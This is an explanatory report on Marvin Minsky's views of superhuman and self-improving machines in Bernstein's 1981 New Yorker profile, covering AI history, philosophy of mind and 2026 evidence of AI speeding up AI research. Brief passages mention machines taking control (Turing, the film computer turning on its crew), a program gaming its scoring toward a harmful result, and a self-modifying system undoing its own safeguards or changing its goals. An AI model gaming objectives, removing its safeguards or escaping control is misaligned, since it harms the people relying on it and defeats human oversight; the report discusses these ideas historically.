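# Marvin Minsky on machines surpassing humans in Jeremy Bernstein's 1981 New Yorker profile

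## Who were Bernstein and Minsky, and what was the 1981 profile?

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. On 14 December 1981 The New Yorker published "A.I.", a long profile of him by Jeremy Bernstein (1929–2025), a theoretical physicist on the magazine's staff. Most of it covers Minsky's life and the programs that he, his colleagues and his students wrote. In a few passages Minsky talks about machines that might one day equal or surpass people. He has a reputation for bold predictions about such machines, much of it based on what other journalists printed, and Bernstein gave him space to explain his views.

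In this report, a "superhuman machine" is one that is more capable than people across most mental work. A program that beats the world backgammon champion, like the one in the profile's opening pages, is superhuman at most in a narrow sense. "Self-improvement" means a machine changing its own workings so that it becomes more capable, possibly repeatedly.

Neither idea was new in 1981. The British mathematician Alan Turing argued in a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added a mechanism in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, he argued, so a machine better than any person at all intellectual work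 could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

### Two careers

Minsky grew up in New York and went to Harvard after serving in the Navy. He graduated in 1950 and earned a doctorate in mathematics at Princeton in 1954, according to MIT News' *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88*. In 1951, during his first year at Princeton, he built the first neural network simulator. A neural network is a machine or program made of many simple units whose connections change as it learns.

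Minsky told Bernstein in the profile that he and a fellow student, Dean Edmonds, built the device with about three hundred vacuum tubes and forty control knobs. The positions of the knobs held the machine's memory. As it learned, a gyropilot from a surplus B-24 bomber turned the knobs through electric clutches. In a very small way, the machine altered itself to improve its performance, though only by moving knobs that its builders had supplied. Minsky later became the best-known critic of a rival design, the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network for recognising shapes.

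The laboratory Minsky built at MIT has several founding dates because its name and standing changed. He joined the university in 1958 and started an artificial-intelligence group with John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field. Bernstein dates the group to 1958, while MIT News and the Franklin Institute's *Marvin Minsky* date the laboratory to 1959. The group later became part of Project MAC, MIT's large programme of computing research. MIT's provost, Wiesner (1971), announced the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as a new body directed by Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, NASA and the National Science Foundation funded it.

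Accounts also differ on when Minsky stopped directing the laboratory. Bernstein gives 1973, the Franklin Institute 1974, and IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* 1972. The earliest date fits MIT CSAIL's obituary of his successor, *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies*, which has Winston taking over in 1972. Whichever date is right, Minsky no longer ran the laboratory when Bernstein came to see him, and he had held a research chair for years. He was, however, president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981–82, as the Franklin Institute notes, so what he told a general magazine carried some weight as a statement about the field.

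Bernstein earned three degrees at Harvard, ending with a doctorate in 1955 under the physicist Julian Schwinger. He then worked on elementary particles and cosmology at the Institute for Advanced Study, New York University and the Stevens Institute of Technology. From 1961 to 1995 he was also a staff writer at The New Yorker, where, according to the Aspen Center for Physics' *In Memoriam*, he drew on his personal acquaintance with scientists to write profiles of them. He could follow a technical argument better than most journalists, but he was an outsider to AI with no research of his own at stake.

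By 1981, Bernstein had known Minsky for more than thirty years. In a 2011 interview, *'This looks like a bird but no bird looks like this'*, Bernstein remembered arriving at Harvard in 1947 among a crowd of returning veterans. Mathematics students there heard about certain "smart people", including Minsky. Bernstein thought they had been in the same class, although their degrees are a year apart.

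Bernstein had already mentioned Minsky in a November 1966 New Yorker profile of the film director Stanley Kubrick. Kubrick was then making "2001: A Space Odyssey", in which a talking computer runs a spaceship and turns on its crew. Bernstein reported that Kubrick had asked Minsky whether computers like the one he planned for the film were likely by 2001, and had been pleased with the answer.

Minsky's own account is more restrained. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in January 2011, he said that Kubrick came to learn about computer graphics and also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembered replying that their voices would be very good, but that he doubted "they'll understand what they're saying very well". Associated Press' *Marvin Minsky, pioneer of artificial intelligence, dies* (2016) also describes the question as being about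 speech.

Both accounts can be true, since a director might be delighted to hear that a talking computer was plausible and not care whether it could understand. Still, Bernstein wrote soon after the conversation, while the part of the answer that expresses doubt comes from Minsky's memory some forty-five years later, when the year 2001 had already passed.

### How Bernstein made the profile, and what is in it

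Bernstein sought Minsky out about a year before the profile appeared, and the two talked at MIT and at Minsky's home. In *Marvin Minsky*, Bernstein (2011) recalled a house full of gadgets and a tour of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where Minsky told him to be careful of one machine "because it comes after people". It is hard to tell now whether Minsky was joking or simply warning him about a moving robot.

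It was often hard to tell whether Minsky was serious. Bernstein liked to tell a story about a machine that Minsky built on a Navy contract, with a pet hamster in a cage on top. When Minsky switched the machine on, its lights excited the hamster, which ran around the cage while a Navy inspector stared at it. "The next one we build will look like a bird," Minsky told him. Nicholas Negroponte, who worked with Minsky at MIT's Media Lab, said in the MIT News obituary that he "talked in riddles that made perfect sense". There is some risk in taking a single sentence of his about the future as a sober forecast.

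The profile covers biography, the history of computing, and how particular programs work. It also describes the society-of-mind theory that Minsky developed with Papert, in which intelligence arises from many simple parts, some of which have information about the others. Only a small part of the profile is about the far future.

Readers of the profile need to distinguish Minsky's words and views from Bernstein's. Bernstein often quotes Minsky for a whole paragraph, but elsewhere he paraphrases him and occasionally gives an opinion of his own. Only the quotations are good evidence of Minsky's wording, and even there Bernstein chose what to keep.

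### What AI could do in 1981

Bernstein had real achievements to describe, but nearly all of them were narrow. One was MACSYMA, a system for symbolic algebra that researchers at MIT had been building since the late 1960s. It worked with formulas, while ordinary programs of the time calculated with numbers. For example, it could integrate *x* cos *x* to get *x* sin *x* + cos *x*. It could also carry out long algebraic calculations in which a physicist would almost certainly get a sign wrong.

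MACSYMA grew partly out of the work of Joel Moses, a student of Minsky's. In 1961 another of Minsky's students, James Slagle, had written a program that solved integrals of the sort found in first-year calculus exams, largely by trying one transformation after another and following the promising ones. Moses did much better later in the decade by building in more knowledge of which method suits which problem. Much of the gain came from what people knew about calculus and wrote into the program.

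SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, took typed requests in ordinary English. It simulated a robot arm and a table of coloured blocks and pyramids. A user could ask it, for instance, to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box. The program worked out the grammar and which object "it" referred to. It then turned the request into a goal and planned the moves, clearing away anything on top of the block it needed to move. Because it kept a record of its goals, it could also answer questions about why it had made a particular move.

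To someone watching, SHRDLU looked very much as if it understood, because Winograd had given it nearly everything there was to know about its table. He could do this because there was very little to know, but nobody could do it for a place as complicated as a kitchen.

Bernstein also reports trouble with translation, speech and vision, which had all proved harder than they looked in the early years. The US government had largely stopped funding machine translation after an expert committee reported unfavourably on it in 1966. The best speech system from a five-year military programme in the 1970s could recognise about a thousand words, and only in sentences of a restricted form. Vision programs could pick out clean-edged blocks in good light but did badly with ordinary scenes. People use a great deal of background knowledge in each of these tasks without noticing it.

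How to store and organise such knowledge was an open question in 1981. In September, three months before the profile, BYTE's *Artificial Intelligence* told the magazine's computer-hobbyist readers that they could buy off-the-shelf storage for billions of words, enough for most specialised subjects. The hard part, it said, was continually adding new knowledge without ending up with "a nightmarish jumble of patches and outdated material".

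The machines in the profile were very far from superhuman in the broad sense, and many of its readers would have doubted that machines could ever become so. In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, an essay published within a year of the profile, Minsky (1982) took this to be the common view: "Most people think computers will never be able to think."

### The book version and its reviewer

Bernstein reprinted an expanded version of the profile in his essay collection *Science observed* (Bernstein, 1982). The book also has a shorter piece on Kubrick's film and chess, and closes with a separate essay on artificial intelligence. The quotations from Minsky in the following sections come from the magazine text.

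P. W. Anderson (1982), a Nobel laureate in physics at Bell Laboratories and Princeton, reviewed *Science Observed* for Physics Today. He praised the book but objected to its portrait of Minsky. He liked the closing essay, which reminded him of how Douglas Hofstadter ("Gödel, Escher, Bach") might have written "with sufficient prodding and editing". But he found Bernstein's profiles "wart-free", showing scientists as they would wish to appear, and thought some of Minsky's colleagues would gladly have supplied the warts. He also complained that readers came away with "far too positive a view" of AI because its failures were "not visible". His examples were speech recognition, pattern recognition, linguistics, the game of Go and the economic mess of excess software.

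That last charge goes too far as a description of the magazine text. Bernstein mentions difficulties with speech, vision and translation, which correspond fairly closely to Anderson's first three examples, and an expanded version is unlikely to have dropped them. The profile also includes Minsky's second thoughts about his attack on the perceptron, a somewhat unflattering detail.

Anderson's point about the tone is better supported. Bernstein was writing about an old acquaintance he liked, largely from conversations with him. That makes the profile a weak guide to whether Minsky was right about the prospects of AI. It is a much better record of what Minsky believed, since he was talking at length to someone who understood him and was not trying to catch him out. But a friendly writer may leave out the wilder remarks, so some of the caution in what Minsky says about future machines could be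 Bernstein's doing.

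## What did Minsky tell Bernstein about machines equalling or surpassing people?

Bernstein raised the subject before quoting Minsky. The profile opens with a $5,000 backgammon match in Monte Carlo in July 1979, in which a computer program beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa of Italy. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University and a former world champion at correspondence chess, had written the program, BKG 9.8. It ran on a large computer in Pittsburgh, and a satellite link connected it to a robot in Monte Carlo that had a backgammon board on its chest.

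The Afflictor blog post *Backgammon Is Now The First Board Or Card Game* reprints the passage. Bernstein wrote that backgammon now had "in effect, a machine world champion". Speaking for himself, he predicted that checkers, chess, Go and the rest would follow, "quite possibly soon", and asked what that would mean for "our sense of uniqueness and worth".

### How good was the backgammon program?

Berliner was more modest about the match than Bernstein. The program won four of the five games, which came to seven points to one because players can double the stake during a game. Bernstein mistakenly gives the score as seven games to one.

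It was also lucky. *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980), the Scientific American article that Bernstein quotes, describes how the program fell behind in the last game. Its dice outscored Villa's by 31 over the next twelve turns, but it still had only about a 20 per cent chance of winning. Then it rolled a double six and took its last four pieces off the board. Berliner told the dejected Villa they both knew that Villa "was really the better player". When Berliner went through the games some weeks later, he found that Villa had almost always made the technically correct play, while the program had missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice.

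In *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, a paper for specialists, Berliner (1980) pointed out that the match was an exhibition and that Villa's title was not at stake. He estimated that a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of beating a world-class player over seven points, and a much smaller chance over twenty-five. Since he rated his program as an advanced intermediate, its win was a fairly ordinary upset. In his opening, Bernstein includes Berliner's story of the robot getting tangled in a stage curtain but says nothing about the dice.

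Still, the program played well, and the way it played matters for what Minsky says later. Chess programs of the time searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations. In backgammon there are 21 different rolls and about twenty ways to play each, so looking ahead even one turn means considering more than 400 possibilities. BKG did almost no searching. It listed the legal moves, gave each resulting position a score, and played the move with the highest one. The score had the form

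*V* = *A*₁*F*₁ + *A*₂*F*₂ + … + *A*ₙ*F*ₙ,

where each *F* measures some feature of the position, such as how badly one side's pieces block the other's, and each *A* sets how much that feature counts. The *A*s changed slowly as the game went on, because a blockade that matters a great deal early on is worth nothing once the two sides have passed each other.

Berliner and his helpers chose the features and tuned the weights, which took almost four person-years. None of that work would have helped the program to play bridge, let alone hold a conversation. Yet Berliner had been little more than a beginner at backgammon when he started. By 1980 he thought he was still slightly better than the program, but when he asked it for advice, it suggested a better move than his at least one time in twenty. Berliner called this "an omen of things to come".

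### Programs that write programs

Minsky's expectations were more about what ordinary people could do with a computer than about contests. He expected programs that could write other programs. A person with no training would describe informally what they wanted, and the machine would produce a program to do it.

In 1981 this would have been a great change. Programmers had to spell out every step in a formal language, and the computer did exactly what they had written, even if they had meant something else. An informal description leaves out most of the steps. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a program that reminds customers who have not paid. Someone has to decide whether to remind a customer who has paid half, or who posted a payment yesterday. A human programmer settles many such points without asking because he knows roughly how shops work. A program-writing program would need some of the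 same background knowledge, so the forecast depends on machines having common sense, which Minsky thought was very hard to give them.

An AI system of the kind Minsky worked on is itself a program, so a machine that could write any program a person could describe might help to write a better version of itself, though somebody would first have to be able to describe what "better" meant. Minsky did not spell out this consequence in this part of the profile.

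### The goal and the guided evolution

Bernstein gives the most general statement of AI's goal, which is a machine at least as good as people at everything. Such a machine would already be close to superhuman. Computers could calculate faster than any person decades before 1981, so one that matched people at everything else would be ahead of them overall from the start.

Bernstein then gives a familiar objection, that such a machine would only be simulating intelligence. Minsky described the same objection in his essay of the following year, where he thought most people would call what a computer does "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence". He told Bernstein there was "at least a possibility" that the objection was wrong. His reasons are part of his theory of how a mind could be built out of mindless parts. The remark is a very cautious forecast, because it rules out a confident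 "never" but puts no probability on success. A person could accept it and still think that nobody would ever build the machine.

Minsky went further and compared AI to evolution, which has already produced human intelligence without anyone planning it. He suggested that people guide the process in AI and so speed it up.

In nature, variations arise by chance, and those that help an animal leave offspring become more common. Each round of testing takes a generation. An engineer can skip much of this. He can see that a program fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and add it the same afternoon. He can also copy a good method from one program into a very different one, while unrelated species have no comparable way to borrow each other's organs. Berliner's work on BKG was a small case of this guided evolution. He tried one way of scoring positions, found where it went wrong, and replaced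 it twice before he had one that worked.

The comparison gives no reason for machines to stop at the human level if people can steer their evolution that far. Natural selection did not aim at human intelligence, and the human brain has limits that do not apply to computers, such as a skull that has to pass through the birth canal. A reader may infer that machines could surpass people, but Minsky does not draw that conclusion in the profile.

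There is also a fair argument against drawing that conclusion too quickly. People guiding a machine's development can recognise and correct it when it is worse than they are at a task, but they may not be able to tell which of two machines is better when both surpass them. Berliner's experience partly answers this, since he was well on the way to building a program that played backgammon better than he did. He could do that because a stronger program wins more games, and its author need not understand why. Much of what people mean by intelligence can't be scored this way, and there the objection still has some force.

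### Common sense before chess

Minsky put little weight on machines winning games. A machine with a child's common sense would impress him more than one that could beat a chess master.

This reverses the usual order of difficulty. A machine that plays chess well looks clever because chess is hard for people, but the rules fit on a page and everything relevant is on the board. A five-year-old knows that milk runs out of a tipped cup, that a toy under a blanket still exists, and a great many other things that nobody wrote down for her. SHRDLU could handle its table of blocks without any of this knowledge.

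By that standard, the match in Monte Carlo was poor evidence that machines were catching up with people in general. Bernstein begins with a machine champion and asks what is left for human pride, but Minsky was waiting for a machine to do something so ordinary in a child that no parent would boast about it. The remark also makes his caution about timing more reasonable, because in 1981 nobody could measure how far AI was from a child's common sense, whereas Berliner could measure how far his program was from beating Villa.

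### The "fantasy" of self-improvement

The profile ends with Minsky saying he hopes the whole system "can figure out how to make itself better", which he calls his fantasy.

"Figure out" implies more than learning. Minsky's learning machine of 1951 could only turn the knobs it had been given. A system that figures out how to make itself better has to find its own weaknesses and think of a remedy, perhaps one that its makers had not considered. Berliner had a modest version of the same ambition for BKG. He wanted the program to perceive its own weaknesses and modify itself to correct them, and he hoped it would eventually get stronger by studying its own games. But he admitted, about tuning the program's judgement automatically, "I do not yet know how to do it that way." That was the state of the art when Minsky called his idea a fantasy, and the word seems about right.

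I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" started from a machine that already surpassed every human designer. Minsky's sentence does not contain that argument. He does not say how capable the system would have to be before it could begin improving itself, or whether it would do so more than once.

Even repeated improvement need not lead to an explosion. Suppose that the first round raises a machine's ability by an amount *g*, and that each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed *g*/(1 − *r*). With *r* equal to one half, the total is at most twice the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains add up without limit. Real research is far messier, but people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau disagree largely about whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Minsky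 did not indicate in his closing words which he expected.

Minsky plainly liked the idea, though. A fantasy here is something a person would enjoy seeing come true, and the profile ends with Minsky hoping this one will.

### What he left unsaid

In the conversations Bernstein quotes, Minsky gives no date for a machine that equals people. The closest phrase to a date is "quite possibly soon", which Bernstein himself wrote about board games. By contrast, eleven years earlier in Life magazine, Darrach (1970) had quoted Minsky on what would happen in "from three to eight years".

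Minsky does not describe a danger either, or explain how people would keep control of a system that was rewriting itself. He must have known that a program could follow its instructions to a bad result, because programmers dealt with small cases of this all the time. Berliner describes one in his specialist paper on BKG. Suppose a program has to keep suffering low, and its author defines suffering as intensity multiplied by duration, *S* = *I* × *D*. If the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the easiest way to make *S* small is to reduce *D* to zero, so the program recommends suicide. Berliner called this fault the "suicide construction" and fixed it by freezing any quantity that the program might push in the wrong direction. He was giving advice on how to score positions and was not thinking of superhuman machines. But a machine that could alter its own workings might also unfreeze the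 quantity, so the fix would not obviously carry over to the system Minsky hoped for.

Bernstein writes that he and Minsky discussed at length whether people will feel more alienated as machines take over more of what only humans used to do, but he does not report what Minsky said. This is more or less the question about "uniqueness and worth" from the profile's opening page.

### How the forecasts stand in 2026

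Bernstein was right about games, although "soon" was optimistic. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Berliner's hope for a backgammon program that learned from its own games came true in the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained a neural network, TD-Gammon, by having it play against itself. It came close to the level of the best human players. Deep Blue also supported Minsky's view of chess, since it beat Kasparov without having any common sense.

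Minsky's forecast about programming has also come true. People with no training now describe a program in ordinary language and get one that works. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how large a job a model can take on by its "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements. After newer tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

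The fantasy of self-improvement has partly come true, as AI now does some of the work of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up one leading developer. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

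Whether the gains will compound is still in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if they do, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether they do depends on whether *r* is above or below 1, and a doubling at one company over one year is not enough evidence to determine that.

Models are currently weakest at tasks with no score to aim at. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. To improve itself without human guidance, a system needs good tests so that it can tell when it has succeeded.

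## Why did Minsky think a machine could have a mind?

Minsky thought a machine could have a mind because he thought human minds were made up of ordinary processes, which machines can carry out. Many people who doubted that machines could think believed that people have something extra, such as intuition, a self or free will, which nobody could build. Minsky replied that each of these supposedly simple things would turn out, when analysed, to be a great many ordinary processes.

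### Turning intuition into steps

In both the profile and his 1982 essay, Minsky used the example of a program that his student Thomas Evans wrote to solve the analogy puzzles in intelligence tests. These puzzles ask, "Figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these five figures?" Bernstein dates Evans's thesis to 1963, while Minsky dates the program to 1964.

Computer vision was too unreliable at the time, so Evans typed the figures in, using a small language of his own in which a line was defined by two points. The program worked out how the parts of each drawing were related. To find whether a point lay inside a closed curve, for example, it ran a line due north from the point and counted how many times it crossed the curve. An odd number meant inside and an even number outside. In one puzzle, the program found that a large circle in A had moved down in B to surround a small figure.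 It matched the circle to the large figure at the top of C and picked the answer in which that figure had moved down in the same way.

The program did about as well as an intelligent high-school student. Evans and Minsky had found the method by asking themselves in detail how they solved such puzzles. Minsky told Bernstein that this kind of reasoning looks like intuition only until somebody finds the logic in it. Some people were irritated and objected that a machine following a program had no real sense of analogy. Minsky agreed that the machine never "really" knew what a line was, but he believed "there is nothing in us that 'really' knows what a line is, either". In his view, the human visual system labels certain inputs as lines, and the rest of what we know about a line is how it relates to other things.

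He had an even simpler case from 1956, when he worked through an imaginary geometry program on paper. The task was to prove that if two sides of a triangle, AB and BC, are equal, then so are the angles at A and C. People usually draw an extra line to cut the triangle in two. The imaginary program compared triangle BAC with triangle BCA, found that their sides matched, and so proved that their angles did too. It had no information that these were the same triangle under two names. In 1959, a real program written by the physicist Herbert Gelernter found the same proof. Pappus of Alexandria had discovered this proof in antiquity, but Minsky had never heard of it.

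These programs show that a machine can reason by analogy and find a surprising proof. They are weaker evidence about intuition in general, because Evans had already described the drawings in terms of points, lines and insides, and choosing the right terms may be a large part of intuition.

### Why people believe in a separate mind

Consciousness and free will look harder to break into steps. Early in the profile, Bernstein quotes from *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), in which Minsky tried to explain why people find them so confusing. Minsky starts by defining a model. One thing is a model of another, for an observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions about the other. A road map is a good model of a city for a driver, but not for a plumber.

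A person who can answer questions about the world must have a model of the world inside him. This model includes a model of himself, which Minsky calls M\*. He consults M\* to say how tall he is. To say what *kind* of thing he is, he has to describe M\* itself, so he needs a model of M\*, called M\*\*.

Minsky thought M\* had two roughly separate parts. One covers the body as a physical object, and the other covers goals, meanings and dealings with people. Each is useful for different questions. When someone asks the person about his nature, he answers using M\*\*, which represents this division, and says that he has a mind as well as a body. He is describing his model accurately, but he takes the division for a fact about himself. The two parts also overlap in complicated ways, so he gets muddled when he tries to say more.

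Minsky thought people believe in free will because their models of their own minds have gaps. A person who asks how his mind works knows the rules in some areas but not in others. He resents the thought of being controlled by rules, a feeling Minsky traced to childhood dislike of compulsion. He doesn't want to be controlled by chance either, so he adds a third part to the model, the will, about which he can say nothing definite. Whenever he notices a regularity in the will, he moves that piece to the part with rules.

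Minsky concluded that intelligent machines would probably be "as confused and as stubborn as are men" about mind, consciousness and free will. Such a machine might sincerely insist that it had a soul. Its conviction, like a person's, would be evidence only about its model of itself. By this argument, asking a machine whether it was conscious could not settle the question.

The account explains rather well why people *say* they have minds separate from their bodies, but not why a burn hurts. A critic could accept both M\* and M\*\* and still ask why there is any feeling at all. Minsky set out to explain the confusion about minds and bodies, and did not claim to have answered that question. He also admitted that he could not yet describe in detail how the models fit together.

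### Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers thought they had a mathematical proof that minds are not machines. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Roughly, he constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "this system cannot prove *G*". If the system could prove *G*, then *G* would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove *G*, so *G* is true. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a computer is such a system, while a mathematician can reason from outside it and see that *G* is true.

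Minsky answered that the theorem limits only consistent reasoners, and he told Bernstein that neither machines nor mathematicians have to be consistent. Mathematicians take great care when they work inside a formal system, but otherwise they are as inconsistent as anyone else. He compared mathematics to skating in a town that puts red flags where the ice is thin. A sentence that refers to itself is like one of those flags, and an experienced mathematician slows down when he sees one.

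A logician has a serious objection to inconsistent machines. In standard logic, one contradiction is enough to prove anything. From *P* it follows that *P* or *Q* is true, whatever *Q* may be, and adding not-*P* then gives *Q*. An inconsistent machine that drew every possible conclusion would be useless, but no machine has to draw every conclusion. Minsky mentioned a program by Bertram Raphael that stored the fact that each hand has five fingers and deduced that a boy called John had ten. If someone then entered that John had nine, the program kept working and used the most specific information it had.

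The theorem does not apply to a machine that tolerates contradictions in this way, but nobody can guarantee that the machine's conclusions are true. Minsky accepted this for both people and machines, and asked only that they be reasonably careful.

### The society of mind

The society-of-mind theory was Minsky's attempt to explain how all these ordinary processes add up to a mind. It grew out of problems he and Papert had in the 1960s, when they tried to connect a television camera to a mechanical arm so that a computer could pick up objects in the camera's view. The camera tended to pick out shadows instead of objects, and the arm tried to grasp reflections. To deal with such problems, they began to write programs whose parts were partly independent and could call on one another. SHRDLU worked like this too. When one part tentatively classified "pick" as a verb in "pick up the block", another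 could check that a block is something one can pick up.

By 1981 Minsky was looking for what he called an "administrative theory" of the mind. He imagined many simple learning machines, each mainly learning what the others are good at, rather than a few equations as in physics. In a later interview with Jeffrey Mishlove, he said that the part of the brain that handles thirst has no knowledge of how to move muscles, but can call on the part that does. He guessed that there were about four hundred such parts, and admitted that he might have made the number up.

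If Minsky was right, a builder doesn't need to make any single component that understands or wants things in the full human sense. But the theory was hard to test. Minsky told Mishlove that his book on it had a little theory on each of its 300 pages, and that he didn't mind if 250 of them were wrong.

Minsky's 1982 essay applies the same idea to self-awareness, which he calls an illusion. He doesn't deny that people are aware of sights, sounds and thoughts, only that they can look inside and see how their minds work. An inner self that did the understanding would need another self inside it, and so on. People instead have a sketchy model of themselves, which is useful because it leaves nearly everything out.

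Minsky then concluded, though not in Bernstein's profile, that if human self-knowledge is this poor, people might build machines with much better self-knowledge, and in that sense with "even more and better consciousness". They might have to, because a robot should not start a long project without knowing enough about itself to be fairly sure it would stay interested. But he also saw a risk in too much insight. A mind that could observe its own deepest goals might decide it disliked them and change them, throwing away what evolution had taken ages to test.

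He was also more definite about machines improving themselves than he was in the profile. He suggested that a child who happened to get interested in how to learn better could have "exponential learning growth", because each better way of learning would help the child find the next. Machines that learned to learn might become creative in the same way. He wrote that "a generation later" researchers should be experimenting with programs that write better programs to replace themselves. Yet he thought it would be a long time before machines were as smart as people, because nobody knew enough about common sense.

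### Searle's Chinese room

The most famous objection to this view appeared a year before the profile, in Searle's (1980) *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching one set of shapes with another and passing shapes back out. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and a set of questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either. He applied the argument to any program, and named SHRDLU as an example.

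Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also argued that putting the room inside a robot wouldn't help, because signals from a camera would reach the man as more meaningless shapes.

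John McCarthy rejected the inference that the system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll, and argued that Jekyll may understand Chinese under certain further conditions even though Hyde does not. Minsky made a similar reply in the journal that published Searle's paper. He thought that in ordinary minds, one part often fails to understand what another is doing. He also objected to treating "understanding" as something a machine simply has or lacks. Biologists had once looked for a special property called life, but had made progress by studying things like energy and the copying of information.

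In the 1982 essay, Minsky tried to explain what understanding consists of. A child knows what "three" means by counting, by matching things against a standard set, and by seeing a group of two with one more. None of these methods is the real meaning, and if one fails, the child switches to another. Minsky thought a machine with a rich enough network of such methods would understand numbers as well as anyone does.

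Searle could reply that a bigger network is only more symbols, and he was right that good answers alone do not prove understanding. But his memorising man doesn't prove that understanding is absent, because the argument assumes that whatever goes on in a man's head must be understood by *him*, which Minsky denied. The dispute matters less for superhuman machines than it seems to. Searle granted that the answers might be perfect. He also agreed that a machine could think, since brains are machines, and denied only that running a program is enough. If he was right, a machine could still outdo people at all mental work without understanding any of it.

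### Crick's doubts about computers and brains

Bernstein also quotes a more practical worry from Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later studied the brain. In his 1979 Scientific American article *Thinking about the Brain*, Crick warned that comparing brains to computers can mislead. Computers of the time did one thing after another, very fast, while a brain is much slower but handles millions of signals at once and keeps working when some of its cells fail. Crick was not surprised that computers were good at arithmetic and people far better at recognising patterns.

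Scientific American's *Could a machine think?* (1990) describes the standard answer AI researchers gave. Different machines running different programs can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so it does not matter how the brain produces them. This is sound in principle but gives little help in choosing what to build. A method that suits the brain might be hopelessly slow on a computer that takes one step at a time, and the reverse is also possible.

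Crick and Minsky both thought introspection was an unreliable guide to how the mind works. The history site Brewminate quotes another line from Crick's article, "Our capacity for deceiving ourselves about the operation of our brain is almost limitless". This fits well with Minsky's theory of the self-model, but it also casts doubt on his method, since he and Evans had designed the analogy program by asking themselves how they thought.

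### Neural networks

Minsky had begun with brain-like machines himself. After building his learning machine in 1951, he hoped that a big enough network with enough memory loops might "get lucky" and learn to picture things in its head. He told Bernstein he gave this up because either it was a bad idea or it would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he could not afford to build.

Frank Rosenblatt was more hopeful. His 1959 perceptron had 400 light sensors wired at random to 512 units, which passed signals to the units that gave the answer. Rosenblatt claimed that a simple procedure would teach a perceptron to recognise anything it could be wired to recognise. Minsky doubted this at first, but later admired Rosenblatt for guessing a theorem that was hard to prove. Minsky then turned to what no perceptron could learn, no matter how long it trained.

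A small example shows the kind of limit he had in mind. Suppose a perceptron watches two lamps and answers yes when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*,

where each *x* is 1 if its lamp is on and 0 if it is off. It should answer yes when exactly one lamp is on. With both off the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. With one on the answer must be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ are each greater than *t*. But then their sum is greater than *t* as well, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both lamps are on. An extra unit that responds only to both lamps together would solve the problem, but larger pictures can require units that look at the whole picture at once.

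Minsky and Papert proved results of this kind in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). By 1981 Minsky thought the book had been "overkill" because it had settled all the easy questions and left nothing for students. He said ten years had gone by without another significant paper on the subject. His opinion of perceptrons had also improved. He put a spoon behind a bowl and told Bernstein that a perceptron could not connect the two visible ends, but that people also need an additional process to do this. He said a tiny perceptron was so simple and useful for certain jobs that he would be astonished if nature had not used it.

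Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers between input and output. Their builders train them by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it slightly, a method that became popular in 1986. The model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion adjustable numbers, compared with the forty knobs on Minsky's 1951 machine.

This counts against Minsky's judgement about how to build an intelligent machine. Of his two explanations, the one about size was much nearer the truth, and even "millions" was too low. He told Bernstein that students still wrote to ask why he didn't build a nervous system that would create intelligence by itself, and those students were closer to the answer than he thought. He expected researchers to analyse common sense and then program it, but large networks learned much of theirs from human writing, without anyone first working out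 the steps.

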